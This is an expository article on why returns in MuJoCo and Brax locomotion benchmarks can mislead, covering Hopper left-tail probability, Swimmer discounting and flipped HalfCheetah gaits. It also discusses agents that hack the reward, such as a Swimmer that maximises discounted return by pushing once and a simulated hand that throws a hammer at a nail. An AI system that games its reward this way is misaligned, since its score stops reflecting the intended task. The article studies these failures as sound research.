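Ten frames spread over 1,000 steps are about 100 steps apart, or 1.5 seconds if a step lasts 0.015 seconds, as in Humanoid. A dropped object takes about 0.27 seconds, or 18 steps, to fall from a height of 0.45 metres to 0.105 metres. A sitting body takes somewhat longer to topple over, but the whole fall still fits easily between two frames.

From a strip like this, a reader can therefore tell the time of a fall to within about 100 steps at best. In HumanoidStandup, those 100 steps are worth up to 11,500 points, so even a careful reader could only roughly estimate the episode's return from the frames.

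Brief events can be missing from a strip of still frames. If an agent topples over and sits up again between two frames, it will look as if it had been sitting all along. An event that lasts 18 steps has roughly an 18% chance of appearing in a strip with a frame every 100 steps. To be sure of catching it, a researcher would need a frame every 18 steps, or about 56 for the whole episode, which is too many for most printed pages.

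An agent that falls and stays down will be on the ground in every later frame, so there is no reason to doubt that the PPO agent fell in its episode. The description of the CNAP agent as trying to get up is harder to check. He and colleagues had the video, but in a row of still images, an agent pushing itself up can look the same as one that is only twitching.

The 2026 paper that introduces HTC² has frame strips too, with twelve frames for each of six tasks, labelled from $t = 0$ to $t = 11$. It doesn't state how far apart the frames are. If $t$ counts steps, each strip covers about 1% of a standard 1,000-step episode. If the frames are spread evenly over the whole episode, they are about 90 steps apart. The text describes a two-legged body in a standing task starting at an angle, straightening up and then making balancing adjustments. That sounds like more than twelve consecutive steps,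 but it isn't enough to determine the spacing.

This matters less than it might, because *Multi-Horizon Future Discovery for Physics-Informed Exploration* uses its frames just to describe how the trained agents move on each task. The caption presents them "only as a qualitative inspection". There are no strips of the competing methods and no claim that HTC² agents move better than others. The paper compares methods using returns and the tests with altered physics.

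### Which agent and which episode to film

He and colleagues made two choices that left little room for favouritism. They filmed the agents after the last training iteration, so they did not pick a moment in training when CNAP happened to be ahead. They also took the frames at equal intervals instead of choosing the most flattering poses within an episode.

The video frames compare the baseline with one of the four CNAP variants, Manual-Gaussian, which was one of the two variants that learned fastest on the other tasks. The other three may behave differently on HumanoidStandup. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the seed or the episode.

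The choice of episode alone can make two similar agents look very different. Suppose again that both agents stay sitting in half of their episodes. With one recording of each, the chance of getting a sitting CNAP agent and a fallen PPO agent is 25%. A researcher who records three episodes of each and chooses which to print has a 77% chance of finding such a pair. With five of each, the chance is 94%. Nothing suggests that He and colleagues chose their episodes this way.

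The simplest remedy is to set a rule for choosing episodes before recording any. Researchers could, for example, film the first test episode of every seed and start both methods from the same poses. Five seeds and two methods would give ten strips, which fit on one page. If there is room for only one strip per method, the episode with the median return is a reasonable choice, perhaps with the worst one beside it to show how the agent fails. An algorithm can also select the clips, as in later work with the video game Frogger. Whatever the rule, printing each episode's return and the agent's average under the strip takes one line and lets readers see whether the episode was typical.

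## Hopper: two gaits with the same return and different risks of falling

*Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) shows two policies for the one-legged Hopper that have about the same mean return. One hops upright and is very stable. The other has a curved gait that is sometimes faster but unstable.

The evidence for Hopper includes a measurement as well as pictures, whereas the evidence for HumanoidStandup was one filmed episode per agent. Rahn and colleagues changed each policy slightly by training it for one more step, then ran the changed policy for an episode. They did this 10,000 times, starting from the original policy each time. Changed versions of the curved gait failed much more often than those of the upright one.

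### The return landscape and left-tail probability

A policy network consists of a long list of numbers, its parameters, which the formulas below call $\theta$. Rahn and colleagues removed all other sources of variation. The policy always takes the same action for the same observation, the physics has no randomness, and every episode starts from the same state $s_I$. Each $\theta$ therefore has exactly one return:

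$$R(\theta) = G_\theta(s_I)$$

This mapping from parameters to return is called the return landscape. On a map of it, $\theta$ is a location and the return is the height of the ground there.

One training step moves the policy to a nearby location $u(\theta, X)$, where $X$ stands for the chance involved in the step. For TD3 and SAC, $X$ is the random sample of 256 stored experiences from which the algorithm computes the step. The return after the step is

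$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = R(u(\theta, X))$$

Since $X$ is random, this return is random too, and its distribution is the post-update return distribution. To measure how often a step ruins the policy, Rahn and colleagues define the left-tail probability (LTP):

$$\text{LTP}(\theta) = P\left[\,0 \le \mathcal{R}(\theta) < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{mode}\,\right]$$

The mode is the most common return, estimated by sorting the returns into 100 bins and taking the midpoint of the fullest one.

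Suppose that 1,000 different updates to policy A all lead to a return of 2,000. Of 1,000 updates to policy B, 900 lead to a return of 2,200, and the other 100 lead to an early fall and a return of 200. Both policies have a mean return of 2,000, but the standard deviation is 0 for A and 600 for B. B's mode is 2,200, so returns below half of that, 1,100, count as the left tail. The left-tail probability is therefore 10% for B and zero for A.

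The left-tail probability compares a policy only with its own usual return, so a policy that barely hops can have a perfect score of 0%. It also works only if failures are in the minority. If 600 of B's updates led to a return of 200, the mode would be 200 and the left-tail probability would drop to zero.

### The spread among 600 policies

Rahn and colleagues trained TD3, SAC and PPO with 20 seeds each on four Brax tasks (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d). They saved 10 versions of the policy, called checkpoints, from every run, which gave them 600 policies per task. TD3 and SAC trained for a million steps and PPO for 60 million, because PPO needs more experience to reach a comparable level. The researchers then applied 1,000 separate single updates to each policy and ran every updated policy for 1,000 time steps, for a total of millions of episodes.

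Policies with similar mean returns had very different spreads. On Hopper, the means reached about 3,000 and the standard deviations about 1,000. Many policies had a left tail, and in the worst cases roughly 10% of updates cut the return by at least half.

These estimates are fairly precise. With 1,000 updates, a measured left-tail probability of 10% has a 95% margin of error of about two percentage points, and a policy with no observed failures could have a true failure rate of up to 0.4%.

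Drops this large can greatly change a reported score. If a researcher evaluates policy B after one more training step, there is a 90% chance of getting 2,200 and a 10% chance of getting 200, although the training has hardly changed. Rahn and colleagues therefore argue that the distribution of returns around $\theta$ represents an agent's performance better than the return at $\theta$.

To check whether the single starting state caused the left tails, they also started Ant and Walker2d episodes from states that TD3 had visited during training, and the tails remained. Returns also varied a lot after single updates on humanoid and four-legged tasks from DeepMind's control suite and on four Atari games. However, the Atari distributions often had other shapes, which left-tail probability does not describe well.

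### The curved gait and the upright gait

SAC produced both Hopper policies in the pictures. The curved gait's post-update returns have a thick left tail, which pulls their mean below the most common return, while the upright gait's returns cluster tightly around their mean. The curved gait is thus a real example of B, and the upright gait of A. Their mean returns are the same because the curved gait's higher usual return makes up for its failures.

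The pictures show the original policies before any update, so a viewer sees an unstable way of hopping but not necessarily a fall. The 10,000 updates provide some independent evidence that the gait is unstable.

Rahn and colleagues also mapped the return landscape around each policy. They computed two different updates from the same starting point, used them as axes, and plotted the return for combinations of up to three times each update in either direction. They zoomed in twice, and the finer maps resembled the original. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. For certain kinds of task, the landscape can be so rough that it has no slope for a training algorithm to estimate. The two zooms are consistent with this theory but don't establish that Hopper is such a task.

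The evidence linking gait to the left tail is much weaker than the evidence about the returns themselves. Rahn and colleagues chose the two policies as an illustration, and they knew which was which when they described the gaits. They also published clips of other policies with similar means and different spreads, and report that policies with a high left-tail probability generally looked less stable. But they do not count how many did, and nobody rated the clips without knowing the numbers.

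A blind test would be easy to run with the same 600 policies. A researcher could draw 20 random pairs with similar mean returns but different left-tail probabilities, and ask a viewer which body in each pair looks less steady. A viewer who guessed every time would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time. A program could also measure how far the torso leans, just as later work on Humanoid turns impressions of a gait into numbers.

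### What happens just before a fall

A low return after an update could have two causes. The update might make the whole gait worse, so that the agent receives less reward at every step, or the gait might stay as good as before until something suddenly goes wrong.

To find out which, Rahn and colleagues randomly picked 10 TD3 policies for each task from those with a left-tail probability above zero. For each policy, they found a successful updated version, with a return within 10% of the mean, and a failing one, with a return below half the mode. They then plotted the failing version's cumulative reward against the successful version's at each time step.

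Nearly all the curves followed the diagonal at first, so both versions were earning reward at the same rate. Many then abruptly turned flat because the failing version stopped earning reward while the other continued. If the update had made the whole gait worse, the curves would have risen more slowly than the diagonal from the start. A uniformly bad gait could also have earned less than half the mode, so this result doesn't simply follow from the definition of a failing version.

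On Walker2d, the misstep ends the episode. HalfCheetah doesn't end episodes this way, and the agent gets stuck in a position where it gets little reward, although it sometimes recovers and returns to its earlier rate of reward. The Hopper and Ant curves support the same conclusion.

In a frame strip of one Walker2d pair, the two gaits also look similar until just before one of the bodies falls. To tell them apart, a viewer would therefore have to watch until the misstep rather than a short clip from early in the episode.

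### Looking for steadier policies nearby

Rahn and colleagues next asked whether a policy with many failing neighbours is close to a steadier one. They took pairs of TD3 policies with similar mean returns and different spreads, and mixed their parameters:

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, each parameter in the new network is the average of the corresponding parameters in the two old ones. There is no obvious reason this network should be able to hop at all.

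When both policies came from the same training run, the return usually stayed high along the whole path between them, even when they were at least 100,000 updates apart. The landscape changed from rough to smooth along the way. Between policies from different runs, the path crossed wide stretches of poor return.

A larger experiment confirmed this. For each task, it used 500 pairs from the same run and 500 from different runs, with 100 mixtures per pair. A mixture counted as a collapse if the mean return around it fell below 10% of the lower of the pair's two original returns. Collapses were far rarer for pairs from the same run than for pairs from different runs, and a smaller version of the experiment on four Atari games gave the same result.

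Rahn and colleagues suggest that each run may specialise in one family of behaviours. This would fit the odd Humanoid gaits, which differed from seed to seed. But their experiment measured only returns, so it doesn't show whether the gait stays the same along a path.

Mixing requires a steadier policy to aim for. Without one, a researcher can try to get there by filtering the updates:

1. Estimate the post-update return distribution of the current policy by trying out many updates.
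2. Let TD3 propose an update, and estimate the distribution for the policy it leads to.
3. Compare the mean of the worst 10% of returns in the two distributions.
4. If the new mean is clearly lower, reject the update and restore the earlier state. Otherwise, keep the update.

The mean of the worst 10% is a form of conditional value at risk (CVaR). In the toy example, it is 2,000 for policy A and 200 for policy B. Rahn and colleagues used it instead of the left-tail probability because of the first blind spot above. A filter that only lowered the left-tail probability could produce a policy that hardly moves.

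They tested the filter on at least 10 policies per task, with five runs from each. Averaged over the four tasks, the filter had lowered the left-tail probability more than ordinary TD3 had after 40 training steps. It takes a lot of computation, because checking one proposed update requires many trial updates and a whole simulated episode for each.

Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, looked for a cheaper way. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict the return. They had the critic predict a whole distribution of returns and penalised predictions with heavy tails, meaning frequent extreme values. They trained each method for 60 million steps with ten seeds and measured the standard deviation of the post-update returns:

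| Task | PPO | Filtered updates | Heavy-tail penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2d | 799 | 643 | 196 |

On Hopper, the penalty cut the spread by 75%, and filtering cut it by 12%. On HalfCheetah, both methods gave a larger spread than plain PPO. The comparison isn't entirely fair to filtering, because the standard deviation also counts unusually good returns, which the filter isn't designed to prevent. Jabs and colleagues report that returns stayed similar with the penalty on the three tasks where it helped, but they did not look at gaits, so we don't know whether their steadier Hopper policies also hop more upright.

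### From changed parameters to a safer gait

The parameters stay fixed once training ends, so a left-tail probability of 10% does not mean that the robot will fall in 10% of its episodes. Rahn and colleagues suggest only that a policy with a smaller tail may "possibly" cope better with other disturbances.

That is plausible because changing the parameters affects the body only by changing the actions. A gait that survives many slightly different sets of actions should also survive some noise in the motors, and perhaps a slippery floor.

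Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, formalize this argument and test it. Their proposition relates the size of the parameter changes a policy tolerates to the size of the action changes it tolerates. As stated, the proposition sets an upper limit on the tolerated action changes but doesn't guarantee a minimum, so the experiments are more useful.

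They compared ordinary PPO with SAM+PPO. Before each update, SAM+PPO shifts the parameters in the direction that hurts the return most and computes the update from there, which favours policies with flat surroundings. They also included RARL, which trains the agent against an opponent that disturbs it. Each method had five seeds and 100 evaluation episodes. The table shows average returns on MuJoCo's Hopper before and after each change:

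| Change | PPO | RARL | SAM+PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the actions | 3,217 → 1,467 | 2,819 → 1,645 | 3,766 → 2,312 |
| Torso 20% heavier | 3,215 → 1,556 | 3,136 → 3,078 | 3,499 → 3,508 |
| Friction 12% lower | 3,075 → 1,580 | 3,136 → 2,161 | 3,500 → 2,728 |

PPO lost about half of its return in every case, while SAM+PPO lost nothing with the heavier torso and 22% with the lower friction. This supports the argument, but the comparison is between training methods, not between policies with equal returns. SAM+PPO also did better before any change, so it may have learned a better gait. RARL, which does not aim for flat surroundings in parameter space, did almost as well with the heavier torso.

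One of Rahn and colleagues' experiments suggests the opposite. They trained new networks to copy the actions of TD3 policies, a method called behaviour cloning, and checked how closely each copy matched its original. A correlation of 1 would mean that the values had the same ranking and relative spacing, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relation.

| Task | Correlation of mean returns | Correlation of left-tail probabilities |
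|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.994 | 0.763 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.995 | 0.976 |
| Hopper | 0.753 | 0.449 |
| Walker2d | 0.973 | 0.218 |

On Walker2d, the copies had almost the same mean returns as their originals, but their left-tail probabilities were only loosely related to those of the originals. This may be partly because the copies didn't reproduce the gaits exactly, or because updating a copy involves a different training objective. Still, the result suggests that left-tail probability depends on more than the gait. Two networks may move a body in much the same way but differ in how easily a training step makes them perform much worse.

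Neither study tested this directly. A direct test would take pairs of policies with equal mean returns and different left tails, like the two Hoppers, keep their parameters fixed, and push the robots or change the floor.

### How much an unchanged policy varies

Flageat and colleagues measure something closer to what a user would experience. They leave the parameters alone and run the same policy many times in an environment with noise. Their measure of spread is the median absolute deviation (MAD):

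$$\text{MAD} = \text{median}\left(\,|G_i - \text{median}(G)|\,\right)$$

Here $G_i$ is the return of episode $i$. Half of the episodes lie within this distance of the median return. With the MAD as the spread, their adjusted score is

$$\text{score} = \text{average return} - \alpha \times \text{MAD}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the multiple that the user chooses.

They ran each policy for 256 episodes on Brax's Ant and HalfCheetah, with ten seeds per method. Besides SAC and TD3, they tested evolution strategies (ES), which try out many randomly altered copies of a policy and move towards those with higher returns. A variant, R-ES, also rewards consistency. The ranking on Ant with a varying starting state depends on $\alpha$:

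| Method | Average return | MAD | Score with α = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 7,269 | 1.70 | 3,646 |
| ES | 5,306 | 0.31 | 4,627 |
| R-ES | 5,156 | 0.11 | 4,865 |
| TD3 | 4,796 | 0.74 | 2,394 |

SAC ranks first by average return but third by the adjusted score. Its returns typically deviate by less than two points out of 7,000, and R-ES overtakes it only if the user would give up about 1,300 points of average return to reduce the deviation by one point, which few users would do. With noise in the actions, SAC's typical deviation is 119, and that threshold drops to about 17 points.

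On Ant, ES and R-ES had a smaller spread than SAC and TD3 under every kind of noise, but on HalfCheetah, plain ES had a larger spread than TD3 under four of the five kinds.

Under one kind of noise, which altered the parameters as in the Hopper experiment, R-ES had a spread of 0.00 and an average return of 6 on Ant. A policy can be perfectly reproducible because it reliably achieves nothing, just as a policy that hardly hops can have no left tail of low returns.

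The median absolute deviation can also miss the risk of falling. Suppose the 1,000 returns of policy B came from 1,000 episodes of one unchanged policy, with 900 returns of 2,200 and 100 of 200. The median is 2,200, and 900 of the returns equal it, so the median absolute deviation is zero. The score therefore does not penalise the policy, even though the robot falls in one episode out of ten.

The same goes for the robot that burns the eggs on 15% of mornings, provided its good breakfasts are all equally good. Flageat and colleagues chose the measure because a few outliers hardly affect it, but this means it can miss rare falls, which would increase the standard deviation. In their appendix, they repeat the analysis with the standard deviation and find similar trends, so their conclusions about Ant and HalfCheetah do not seem to depend on the choice of measure.

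Tolerance to parameter changes and consistent returns may go together. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) randomly changed the parameters of trained policies and measured how large a change it took for half of the altered versions to fail at the task. ES policies tolerated larger changes than PPO policies in every setting they compared. PPO's tolerance was just as low for changes in the direction of its own updates. ES also gave consistent returns on Ant in the other study. However, the two studies share only one task, HalfCheetah, where ES's returns were much less consistent than on Ant, and neither study included Hopper.

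ES also earned lower returns than SAC on Ant, as the table above shows, and Nisioti and colleagues found that reinforcement-learning methods outperformed ES on HalfCheetah. They think ES smooths over narrow peaks in the landscape, which are steep enough for other methods to climb.

### Other versions of Hopper

The curved and upright gaits come from Brax's Hopper, and results for one Hopper may not hold for another. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compares the versions in OpenAI Gym and DeepMind's control suite. Both use the MuJoCo physics engine, but the tasks differ in three ways. DeepMind's Hopper has an extra joint. Its reward per step is always between 0 and 1, while Gym's is a reward for speed plus a survival bonus, minus a small penalty for effort. Gym ends the episode when the body topples over, while DeepMind continues it with a reward of zero.

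With 30 seeds per method, SAC solved Gym's Hopper but struggled with DeepMind's. Two other methods, MBPO and ALM, matched or beat SAC on Gym's version but earned no reward on DeepMind's. Gym's version ends the episode after a fall, but that rule does not explain most of the difference. When Voelcker and colleagues removed it, SAC and ALM scored about the same, and only MBPO got worse.

They did not test Brax's Hopper, so it is unclear which of the two it resembles more, or whether SAC would find a similar pair of gaits in either.

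The movements also differ between versions. DIAYN, an algorithm that learns a set of distinct skills without any task reward, learned various dynamic movements in Gym's Hopper. In DeepMind's, the body went straight into a fixed pose each time and stayed there. Voelcker and colleagues attribute this to the missing termination rule, because a body that is allowed to lie on the ground can hold many different poses, which the algorithm can easily tell apart.

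## Swimmer and HalfCheetah: rising scores for the wrong movement

Swimmer and HalfCheetah have no termination rule, so an episode lasts 1,000 steps even if the body has stopped moving or is lying on its back. In both tasks, researchers have seen agents improve during training and then settle on an unintended movement. In these cases, the learning curve, a plot of average return against training time, rises and levels off just as it would if the agent had learned to swim or run.

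### A Swimmer that curls up

Swimmer is a chain of three rigid links with two powered joints, floating in a two-dimensional pool. The Farama Foundation's *Swimmer* page defines the reward as the forward speed of the body's front tip minus a penalty for torque. The penalty can't exceed 0.2 points per episode, and a step lasts 0.04 seconds. The return is therefore almost exactly a measure of distance:

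$$G \approx \frac{d}{0.04} = 25d$$

where $d$ is the distance covered in metres. There is no survival bonus, so standing still, which earns 5,000 on Humanoid, earns nothing here.

Henderson and colleagues trained four algorithms on Swimmer with five seeds each. The table gives each algorithm's average return with a 95% confidence interval, followed by two results from other researchers. The last column comes from the formula above.

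| Method | Average return | 95% interval | Distance in 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 31 | 21 to 46 | 1.2 m |
| ACKTR | 50 | 42 to 55 | 2.0 m |
| PPO | 107 | 101 to 118 | 4.3 m |
| TRPO | 214 | 141 to 287 | 8.6 m |
| ARS | 361 | not given | 14.4 m |
| Natural gradient, linear policy | 362 | not given | 14.5 m |

Henderson and colleagues saw in video replays that an agent can curl up and flail without properly swimming. They put the return for this at about 130, or roughly 5 metres of progress. If an agent starts near zero and learns to flail, its learning curve rises, and a reader would take that for successful training. They therefore advise showing the policy in action. They don't report how many of their 20 agents flailed, so it's unclear how common the movement is.

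PPO's confidence interval is narrow and lies entirely below the return for flailing, so its agents were consistently poor. TRPO's wider interval is harder to interpret. Three agents that flail for 130 points and two that swim for 340 would average 214. So would five agents with returns of 130, 170, 215, 255 and 300, which might all be swimming at different speeds.

The last two rows show how well the body can swim. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) used natural gradient to train linear policies, like those ARS uses. They set a threshold of 325, 90% of their final score, and checked by eye that policies at this level swam well. Their method reached the threshold after 1,450 episodes, while Mania and colleagues reached it with ARS after 100. In the same comparison, TRPO with a neural network never reached it.

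### Why a strong push can beat swimming

Henderson and colleagues attributed the flailing to the dynamics of the water-like environment. In *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer*, Franceschetti, Lacoux and colleagues (2022) traced the low scores to a setting of the training algorithm instead.

They plotted the body's speed at each of the 1,000 steps for three typical behaviours. One agent undulated like a snake and kept going. The other two were faster than it at the very start but then slowed down. One of these two had thrown its tail forward, ended up in a U shape, and could not generate any more speed.

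A video shows the U shape, but a viewer might conclude only that the agent had failed to learn. The speed plot adds that the agent was faster than a good swimmer for a brief moment. This matters because most algorithms train on the discounted return, not on the undiscounted one that papers report:

$$J = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number up to 1. With the common value of 0.99, a reward 100 steps into the episode counts 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward at the end counts about 0.004% as much. The first 100 steps, or 4 seconds, are a tenth of the episode but have 63% of the total weight. With a discount factor of 0.9999, a reward at the end still counts 90% as much as an immediate one, and the first 4 seconds have about 10% of the weight.

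Suppose one agent pushes off at 1 metre per second for 50 steps and then stops, while another swims at a steady 0.36 metres per second. Their returns with and without discounting are:

| Agent | Undiscounted | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes, then stops | 50 | 39.5 | 49.9 |
| Swims throughout | 360 | 36.0 | 342.6 |

The swimmer's reported score is seven times higher, but at a discount factor of 0.99, the push has the higher discounted return. In this example, swimming overtakes the push at a discount factor of about 0.991. Franceschetti and colleagues made the same calculation with the recorded speeds of their three agents. Throwing the tail forward had the higher discounted return at 0.99, and the snake-like movement did at 0.99999.

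The example also explains why the learning curve rises while the agent learns the wrong movement. If the agent's push improves from 0.5 to 1 metre per second, its undiscounted return rises from 25 to 50 and its discounted return from about 20 to 39.5. Because both rise together, the problem doesn't show in the curve. Switching to steady swimming would raise the undiscounted return, which is the reported score, to 360. But it would lower the discounted return, which training maximizes, to 36, so training doesn't favour the switch.

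Franceschetti and colleagues conclude that the algorithms do find the best behaviour for the discounted return they train on. The push is a poor local optimum only when measured by undiscounted return, so longer training probably would not fix it.

This explanation may not cover every bad Swimmer agent. Franceschetti and colleagues describe a strong local optimum at a return of around 40, or 1.6 metres of progress, which fits a body that pushes once and stops. A flailing agent with a return of 130 travels more than three times as far, so it probably did not stop. It may resemble the other fast starter they describe, which slowed down but kept moving.

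### Testing the explanation

If discounting is the cause, raising the discount factor should produce agents that swim. Franceschetti and colleagues trained TRPO, TD3, SAC and TQC (a variant of SAC) with a discount factor of 0.9999. All four scored above 300, though two were unstable. The paper compares these results with low scores in earlier publications, not with matching runs at 0.99, so settings other than the discount factor may also have differed.

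Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, varied SAC's discount factor on Swimmer, with 30 seeds for each curve. SAC struggled greatly with the task at the default of 0.99 and solved it once they tuned the discount factor, but the result was sensitive to the exact value.

Removing the discount altogether also works. *Policy Evaluation Networks* (2020) had already attributed short-sighted behaviour on Swimmer to discounting. Its method trains a network on 2,000 example policies to predict a policy's undiscounted return, and adjusts new policies to raise their predicted return. All five policies produced this way scored above DDPG, SAC and TD3. ARS doesn't discount either, since it compares the total returns of whole episodes.

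Discounting causes the problem only in combination with how the reward measures speed. According to Franceschetti and colleagues, the task measures speed at the foremost joint, which they call the neck, and throwing the tail forward jolts the neck. (Farama's page places the measurement at the front tip.) Another known fix is to measure speed at the head, which the tail barely affects. Throwing the tail forward then brings little reward, and the local optimum disappears even if the discount factor stays the same.

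A higher discount factor does not suit every task. Hisaki and Ono (2024), in *RVI-SAC*, note that values close to 1 can make training slower and less stable. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, raised the factor from 0.99 to 0.999 on versions of the MuJoCo tasks with no time limit. They measured how far each agent's reward per step exceeded that of a random policy. On Swimmer, this margin grew about eightfold for TD3 and SAC and by 68% for PPO, but shrank by 89% for DDPG. On a Humanoid task that restarts after a fall, the margin shrank by between 42% and 75% for all four algorithms.

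Wan and colleagues found another cause of bad swimming. Their Swimmer never restarts, and in one TD3 run, the recorded angle of the front tip drifted from 0 to −50 radians over a million steps, about eight full turns. The policy kept receiving angles it had never seen. When they converted every angle to its equivalent between −π and π, the margin over a random policy rose by 347% for TD3 and by more than 1,000% for SAC and DDPG. No video frame could have shown this problem, because the body looks the same after each full turn.

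### Reporting both discount factors

Castro recommends that papers state the discount factors used in training and in evaluation, so that readers can see this mismatch. The training value may differ between algorithms, but the evaluation value must be the same for all. For a typical Swimmer result, the values would be 0.99 for training and 1 for evaluation.

Stating both settings would have shown readers that the agents trained mainly for the near future. An agent looks roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, which is 100 steps for a discount factor of 0.99. On Swimmer, that is 4 seconds out of 40. Stating the settings would not have exposed the push, since the same pair is common on tasks where agents learn to run well.

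### HalfCheetah on its head and on its back

HalfCheetah has one front leg and one back leg. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page gives the reward per step as

$$r_t = v_t - 0.1\lVert a_t\rVert^2$$

where $v_t$ is the forward speed and $a_t$ contains the commands to the six powered joints. No term depends on posture, and the episode continues after a fall. A body that slides along on its back at 2 metres per second therefore earns as much as one that runs at 2 metres per second with the same effort.

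Weights & Biases' *Mujoco Demo*, a benchmark note on the CleanRL library's algorithms, describes a PPO agent that reached a return of about 1,700 by walking on its head. With steps of 0.05 seconds, that return requires travelling at least 85 metres in 50 seconds, an average of at least 1.7 metres per second. The note uses this gait to explain why PPO did worse than TD3 and DDPG.

A score of 1,700 does not by itself look like a failure. TRPO averaged 1,254 on an earlier version of HalfCheetah in Henderson and colleagues' experiments, and Mania and colleagues list PPO at about 1,900 after a million steps. These averages don't show which agents were upright.

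Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, shows a HalfCheetah that moves forward while lying on its back, and guesses how training led there:

1. Random actions showed that falling forward earned more than standing still.
2. The agent came to fall forward every time.
3. It then found that one large burst of force produced a backflip, which earned slightly more.
4. Once it always landed on its back, wriggling forward from there was easier to learn than getting up and running.

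This is plausible but untested, and the video shows only the result. Clips saved at several points in training could confirm or refute the order of events.

Discounting explains the push in Swimmer, but not this case. Suppose the agent slides on its back at 2 metres per second, and could spend 40 steps getting up and then run at 10. Ignoring effort, and with a discount factor of 0.99, sliding on is worth 200 points and getting up is worth 669. Running scores much higher under the training objective, but the agent has to learn to run first. If its early attempts on its feet reach only 1 metre per second, getting up is worth 67 points, and training will discourage it. This may also be why the fallen HalfCheetah in the CNAP frames never righted itself.

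Irpan distinguishes such poor local optima from reward hacking, in which an agent finds an unintended solution that earns more than the intended one. The upside-down HalfCheetah is a local optimum, because running would earn more. The Swimmer's push is reward hacking when measured by the discounted return, but not when measured by the return that papers report.

Irpan also points out that the movement looks foolish only because people see the body from outside and already know that running works better. The agent just receives a list of numbers and some positive reward. In another of Irpan's failed runs, the initial network weights happened to produce extreme forces in Reacher, a two-segment arm that should move its tip to a target. These forces made the arm spin at full speed, and small random changes to its actions were not enough to stop it.

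### Paying for posture

One remedy is to penalise bad posture in the task's objective. *FlowOpt Policy* (2026) tests a planning method on HalfCheetah with an objective that rewards speed but penalises a low torso, flipping over and effort. The planner plans only one second ahead, so without the posture penalties it might well choose a fast dive that leaves the body on the ground. Scores under this objective are not comparable with ordinary HalfCheetah returns.

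Adding reward terms can also lead to new unexpected behavior. Irpan retells a story from a talk about a simulated hand that was supposed to hammer in a nail but punched it in with its own limbs. When the researchers added a reward for picking up the hammer, the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail. Irpan heard the story secondhand and had not seen a video of it.

Wan and colleagues restarted HalfCheetah whenever it flipped over and subtracted a penalty from the reward each time. Counting the flips also let them measure this behaviour without watching video. The table shows PPO's results over 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs, with standard errors. The reward per step excludes the penalty.

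| Penalty per flip | Reward per step | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.38 ± 0.33 | 60.9 ± 40.9 |
| 100 | 2.90 ± 0.59 | 2.9 ± 1.5 |

The rewards are within each other's margin of error, but the average number of flips differs by a factor of 20. The large error on the average of 60.9 flips suggests that a few runs flipped very often and the others rarely, so videos of one or two agents could easily have missed the problem.

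### Would a known best score have been enough?

A sceptic could object that readers didn't need a video to distrust these Swimmer scores. Rajeswaran and colleagues published their score of 362 in March 2017, in a paper that Henderson and colleagues cite. PPO's 107 is clearly poor next to that score. The Farama Foundation's *medium v0* dataset page also shows that the specification of the current Swimmer task lists a reward threshold of 360.

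This is a good objection for Swimmer and HalfCheetah, where high scores are public. But a low score shows only that a better one is possible. A swimmer that moved like a snake at 0.11 metres per second would also score about 107, and it would need a different fix from an agent that pushes once and stops.

The history of Swimmer shows how a known best score can mislead. Franceschetti and colleagues list nine papers from 2018 to 2022 that compare or combine reinforcement learning with direct policy search, the family of methods that includes ARS. Such papers often reported that direct search scored much higher on Swimmer, which looked like a strength of direct search. Franceschetti and colleagues attribute the gap to an untuned discount factor and want researchers to reconsider those conclusions.

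The best known score may also come from the wrong movement. In February 2017, the OpenAI Gym website listed a score of 131 for TRPO on Swimmer, almost exactly the return that Henderson and colleagues associate with flailing. An earlier comparison, whose numbers Mania and colleagues reuse, set the threshold for Swimmer at 128.25, which an agent could reach by flailing.

A new task, or a familiar one with a changed reward, may have no earlier score for comparison. Wan and colleagues had none for several of their tasks without restarts, so they rendered videos of the trained policies to judge whether they performed reasonably well. On Swimmer, HumanoidStandup and a modified Ant, none of the four algorithms performed reasonably well in most runs, even with the settings that had earned the highest reward.

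## Humanoid walking tests: turning what is seen into measurements

Researchers discovered most of the odd movements on Swimmer and HalfCheetah by watching videos. Humanoid-robot researchers have since tried to turn such observations into numbers that a program can compute for every episode.

*HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents 27 simulated tasks for a model of the Unitree H1, a full-size humanoid robot. Meser, Bhatt and colleagues (2024) found in *MuJoCo MPC for Humanoid Control* that a controller can score well on Walk, one of these tasks, and collapse soon afterwards.

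### What the Walk reward leaves out

The reward for one step of Walk is a product of four factors:

$$r = h \times u \times e \times s$$

The reward at each step is the product of four factors, which measure head height, an upright torso, low effort and forward speed. Each factor has a maximum of 1, so a perfect episode of 1,000 steps scores 1,000. As in DeepMind's humanoid tasks, multiplying the factors prevents good balance from making up for a lack of speed.

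However, the reward is the same for a wide range of movements:

- The height factor $h$ is 1 whenever the head is at least 1.65 metres above the ground.
- The upright factor $u$ is 1 as long as the cosine of the torso's tilt is at least 0.9, which allows a lean of almost 26 degrees.
- The effort factor $e$ only varies between 0.8 and 1, so even the most violent control costs at most 20% of the reward.
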